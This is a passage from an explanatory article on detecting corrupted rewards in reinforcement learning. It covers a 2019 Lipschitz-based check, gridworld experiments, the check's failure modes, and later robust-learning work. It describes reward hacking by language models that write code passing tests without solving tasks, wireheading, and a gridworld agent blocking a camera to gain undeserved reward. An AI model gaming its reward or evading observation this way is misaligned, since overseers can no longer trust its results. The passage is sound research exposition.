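An unlucky start can also make the check give a wrong answer, which is worse than a tie. Suppose nine cells in a row are all worth 3, but the first three falsely show 10. The whole row meets all three requirements under the count, because each corrupt cell has at least four violations and no sound cell has more than three. But an agent that starts at the corrupt end and has seen only the first four cells has seen three 10s and one 3. The sound cell now has three violations and each corrupt cell has one, so the check marks the sound cell as corrupt and trusts the others.

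The agent would have to see four uncorrupted cells before the count gave the right result. Until then, the false rewards give it an incentive to stay where it is.

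## What did the experiments show, and how far does the result reach?

Mancuso and colleagues tested the online check on two 5×5 grids, Corners and OnTheWay. The false rewards lie on the best route in OnTheWay but not in Corners.

The team trained its agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI published in 2017. PPO lets the agent act for a while, then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far one update can change the policy. It treats every reward as correct, so any protection against false ones has to come from outside PPO. One agent learned from the observed reward and another from the true reward, which a real agent would never have. A third learned from the observed reward after the check had corrected it.

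The agents that trusted the observed reward collected 73 points of it but only 48 points of true reward. Agents with the check earned 64 points of true reward in both grids, the highest total possible. They took longer to learn than an agent that saw the true reward, needing 1.81 times as many episodes (complete runs from the start) in one grid and 2.08 times as many in the other.

### How the totals add up

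The totals fit episodes of eight steps:

| Route | Reward at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Misled agent, observed | 6, 6, 6, 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 73 |
| Misled agent, true | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 48 |
| Best route, true | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 64 |

The misled agent crosses three cells worth 6, reaches one that shows 11 and stays there. It loses 16 points, a quarter of the best total, but by its own count it is 9 points ahead of the best route.

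OnTheWay probably contains a misprint. In the paper's drawing, the corrupt cells lie on a diagonal and have a true reward of 6. The best route crosses one of these cells, so its total reward would be at most 62, not the reported 64. A reward of 6 would also break the Lipschitz condition, because the next cell on the route is one step away and has a reward of at least 8. If the crossed cell has a reward of 8 instead, the total is 64 and the rewards of neighbouring cells on the route differ by at most 1.

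The observed total for this route is also inconsistent. The crossed cell shows 11, so the raw readings add up to 67, but the results table has 64. Perhaps the team recorded the rewards after correction. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding, but they would confuse anyone rebuilding the grid from the drawing.

OnTheWay is the more informative of the two tests. Every optimal policy passes through at least one corrupt state, so only the weaker regret bound applies. On the best route, the cells before and after the corrupt cell are uncorrupted, and they limit its true reward to a range of width 1. The agent passes through the corrupt cell once, so it should lose at most 1 point out of 64, and in the experiment it lost none.

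Both results are roughly what the theory predicts for grids that suit the method. The experiments also show that, in these grids, an agent could recover after learning from rewards that the check later changed. However, the paper gives neither the number of training runs nor the spread between them, and the team warns that the episode counts are noisy. "About twice as many episodes" is a fair reading, but the gap between 1.81 and 2.08 is no evidence that one grid is harder. No agent in the comparison used quantilisation, the randomised choice that Everitt and colleagues adapted to corrupt rewards in 2017, so the results don't show which remedy works better.

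### The team's code

The software builds on nine small grid worlds that DeepMind published in 2017 for measuring safe behaviour. Each has an ordinary reward function, which the agent tries to maximise, and a performance function, which the agent can't see and which measures how well it does what the designers want. These are much like the observed and true rewards in a CRMDP.

Safe-grid-gym connects those worlds to OpenAI Gym, then the usual interface between agents and environments, so that researchers can run standard learning code in them. It combines two earlier programs with the same purpose and adds some toy environments, probably including the two test grids. It also has a new version of DeepMind's boat race, in which the agent sees the last two board positions instead of only the latest. The designers want the boat to go round the course in one direction, and a single board position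 doesn't show which way it is going. When the agent sees two, the true reward can depend only on what it sees, which brings the race closer to a CRMDP.

Safe-grid-agents holds the agents and the training program. A user names a world and an agent in one command, for example the boat race and a simple Q-learning agent, and can have the program search for good settings. The code has a separate category for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent can consult a stronger one. Every such agent must have a function for querying the stronger agent, H, and another for learning how likely each state is to be corrupt. The second requirement follows Everitt and colleagues, whose "richer data" remedy includes this kind of supervision. The 2019 check needs no such supervisor, so the repository has a broader scope than the paper.

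### Where the check fails

The designer has to supply the distance between states, and every guarantee depends on it. Counting steps is a natural choice on a grid, but the scale still matters. The false reward of 11 in Corners differs from its neighbours by 4 and 5. If each step counted as a distance of 5, the false reward would violate nothing, so the check would miss it. If each step counted as one half, a true rise from 7 to 8 between adjacent cells would be a violation.

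Choosing a distance is much harder for camera images, because two frames may differ by only a handful of pixels when a door is open in one and shut in the other. Mancuso and colleagues propose learning the distance instead of writing it by hand, but it would matter a great deal what the distance was learned from. If an agent inferred distances partly from the observed rewards, it could learn to place a corrupt state far away from its neighbours, and the violation would disappear.

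True rewards can also differ sharply between nearby states. Suppose a 5×5 grid has one goal cell truly worth 100 and 24 cells worth nothing. The goal violates the Lipschitz condition with all 24 other cells, while each of them violates it only with the goal. The algorithm therefore marks the goal as corrupt and limits its value to between −1 and 1. Dividing all the rewards by 100 solves this, but then another cell that falsely showed the full reward would also pass. This is a serious restriction because many tasks give a reward only on completion.

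The same difficulty may apply to human values. Some AI safety researchers think these values are fragile, meaning that an outcome missing one important thing could be worth almost nothing. If so, a correct reward would also have sharp drops. The method looks more promising for wireheading, where tampering with the reward signal may produce a reward far higher than in the surrounding states.

The check misses smooth corruption. If five cells in a row are all truly worth 6 but show 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, no two readings differ by more than the distance between their cells, so the check flags none of them and the agent heads for the cell showing 10. The robot that mistakes a corner of the room for its charger has this problem, because its reward rises gradually as it approaches the wrong corner.

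A large number of states is another obstacle. A grid of 25 cells has 300 pairs to compare, but a million states have about 500 billion. An agent that learns from camera images may never see exactly the same state twice, so it can't build a complete list of states to sort. A version for such an agent would have to compare samples of states or groups of similar states, and the proofs don't cover either approach.

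The team also proposes using the check to choose which states to ask a supervisor about, which could save a lot of questions. In the previous section's row of nine cells, the agent has seen three false 10s and one true 3, and the check flags the 3. If the supervisor confirms the 3, the three cells that read 10 can be worth at most 6, 5 and 4, so one answer exposes all three as false. But an agent that asks only about violations would never ask about smooth corruption, which produces none. It would also need to ask about some states that look fine.

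### Later work on corrupted rewards

Much of the later theory assumes that false rewards are occasional. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) allow an adversary to change the rewards by any amount in a limited fraction of training rounds. Even a small fraction can ruin ordinary Q-learning. In a case built on their example, the true reward is 1 for going left and −1 for going right, but in one round in ten the adversary shows −29 for left and 29 for right. The average observed reward is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 29 = −2 for left and 2 for right, so the agent learns to go the wrong way.

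Their solution keeps the history of rewards for each action in each state and splits it in half. The first half sets an upper and a lower cut-off. The algorithm then pulls any extreme values in the second half back to those cut-offs and takes the average. The error shrinks during training to a remainder that depends on the square root of the fraction of rewards that are corrupted. This version assumes the agent gets a fresh sample for every action in every state in each round, which is a strong assumption outside a simulator.

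*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) deals with an agent that learns only from the states it visits. If the genuine rewards contain no random noise, the agent can simply take the median of the reward samples for each action in each state. After enough visits, most of those samples are genuine, so the median is the true reward.

Neither method would help in Corners, where the false cell shows 11 on every visit, because both suit a sensor that is only sometimes wrong. The 2019 check suits a sensor that is always wrong in the same place, so it can find this error. Unlike the other two methods, it needs a distance measure and true rewards that change gradually.

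A third approach limits the total amount of corruption. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) allows corruption to vary from round to round and to affect transitions as well as rewards, as long as the total is bounded. This offers little protection against a permanently false cell, because the bound has to grow with training. The misled agent in Corners receives 25 points of false reward per episode (the difference between 73 and 48), or 25,000 after a thousand episodes.

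Among these later papers, *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) has the setting closest to the Spiky conditions. Part of it assumes, as the 2019 paper does, that true rewards change smoothly. In contextual bandits, the agent sees a situation and picks an option, but its choice doesn't affect which situation comes next. An adversary has a total corruption budget, C. The resulting penalty depends on how smooth the rewards are, how often the best options are nearly tied, and how many dimensions describe a situation. With smooth rewards and few near-ties, the penalty is of order C, but with too many dimensions it also grows with the length of training. This is consistent with the worry about camera images, since smoothness helps much less when two situations can differ in many ways.

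*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines when an attacker can alter rewards to make an agent adopt a policy the attacker has chosen. It covers linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Like the Spiky paper, it studies which property of an environment determines whether corruption succeeds.

Little evidence suggests that this line of work grew out of the 2019 paper. Maity and Mitra, for example, take their model of corruption from robust statistics and compare it with earlier work on bandits, and they don't discuss corrupt reward MDPs in their account of related research.

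### False rewards in language models

Developers often train language models with automatic tests, for instance by rewarding a model when its program passes. The model can then earn reward with code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Some of these reward errors are random and others are systematic, and the difference matters as much here as in a grid environment.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies random errors in rewards. Its main experiments compare responses within a group and, with probability p, flip all of the group's test results, swapping passes and failures. When every response in the group has a test score, a flip reverses the group's learning signal, so the average signal is 1 − 2p times the correct one. With p at 20%, the average signal keeps its direction but has 60% of its strength. The paper attributes this result to its particular way of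 flipping rewards and doesn't extend it to faulty tests in general.

A test that always accepts the same trick behaves more like a corrupt state, because each repetition reinforces the wrong behavior. Using the 2019 check would require a measure of distance between programs such that nearby programs deserve similar rewards. Such a measure is hard to imagine for code, where one wrong character can make a correct solution useless.

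David Lindner, one of Mancuso's three co-authors, has continued to work on the problem. At Google DeepMind, he helped develop MONA, a 2025 training method, with Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and others. Shah had commented on the 2019 team's early proposals. MONA addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, where an agent first does something that looks harmless and later exploits it. It trains the agent on the immediate result of each step and on an overseer's judgment of whether the step is likely to be useful later. The agent gains nothing from preparing an exploit unless the overseer approves of the preparation. One test again used a small grid, where the agent could block a camera to collect more reward than it deserved. Unlike the 2019 check, MONA doesn't try to identify which rewards are false.
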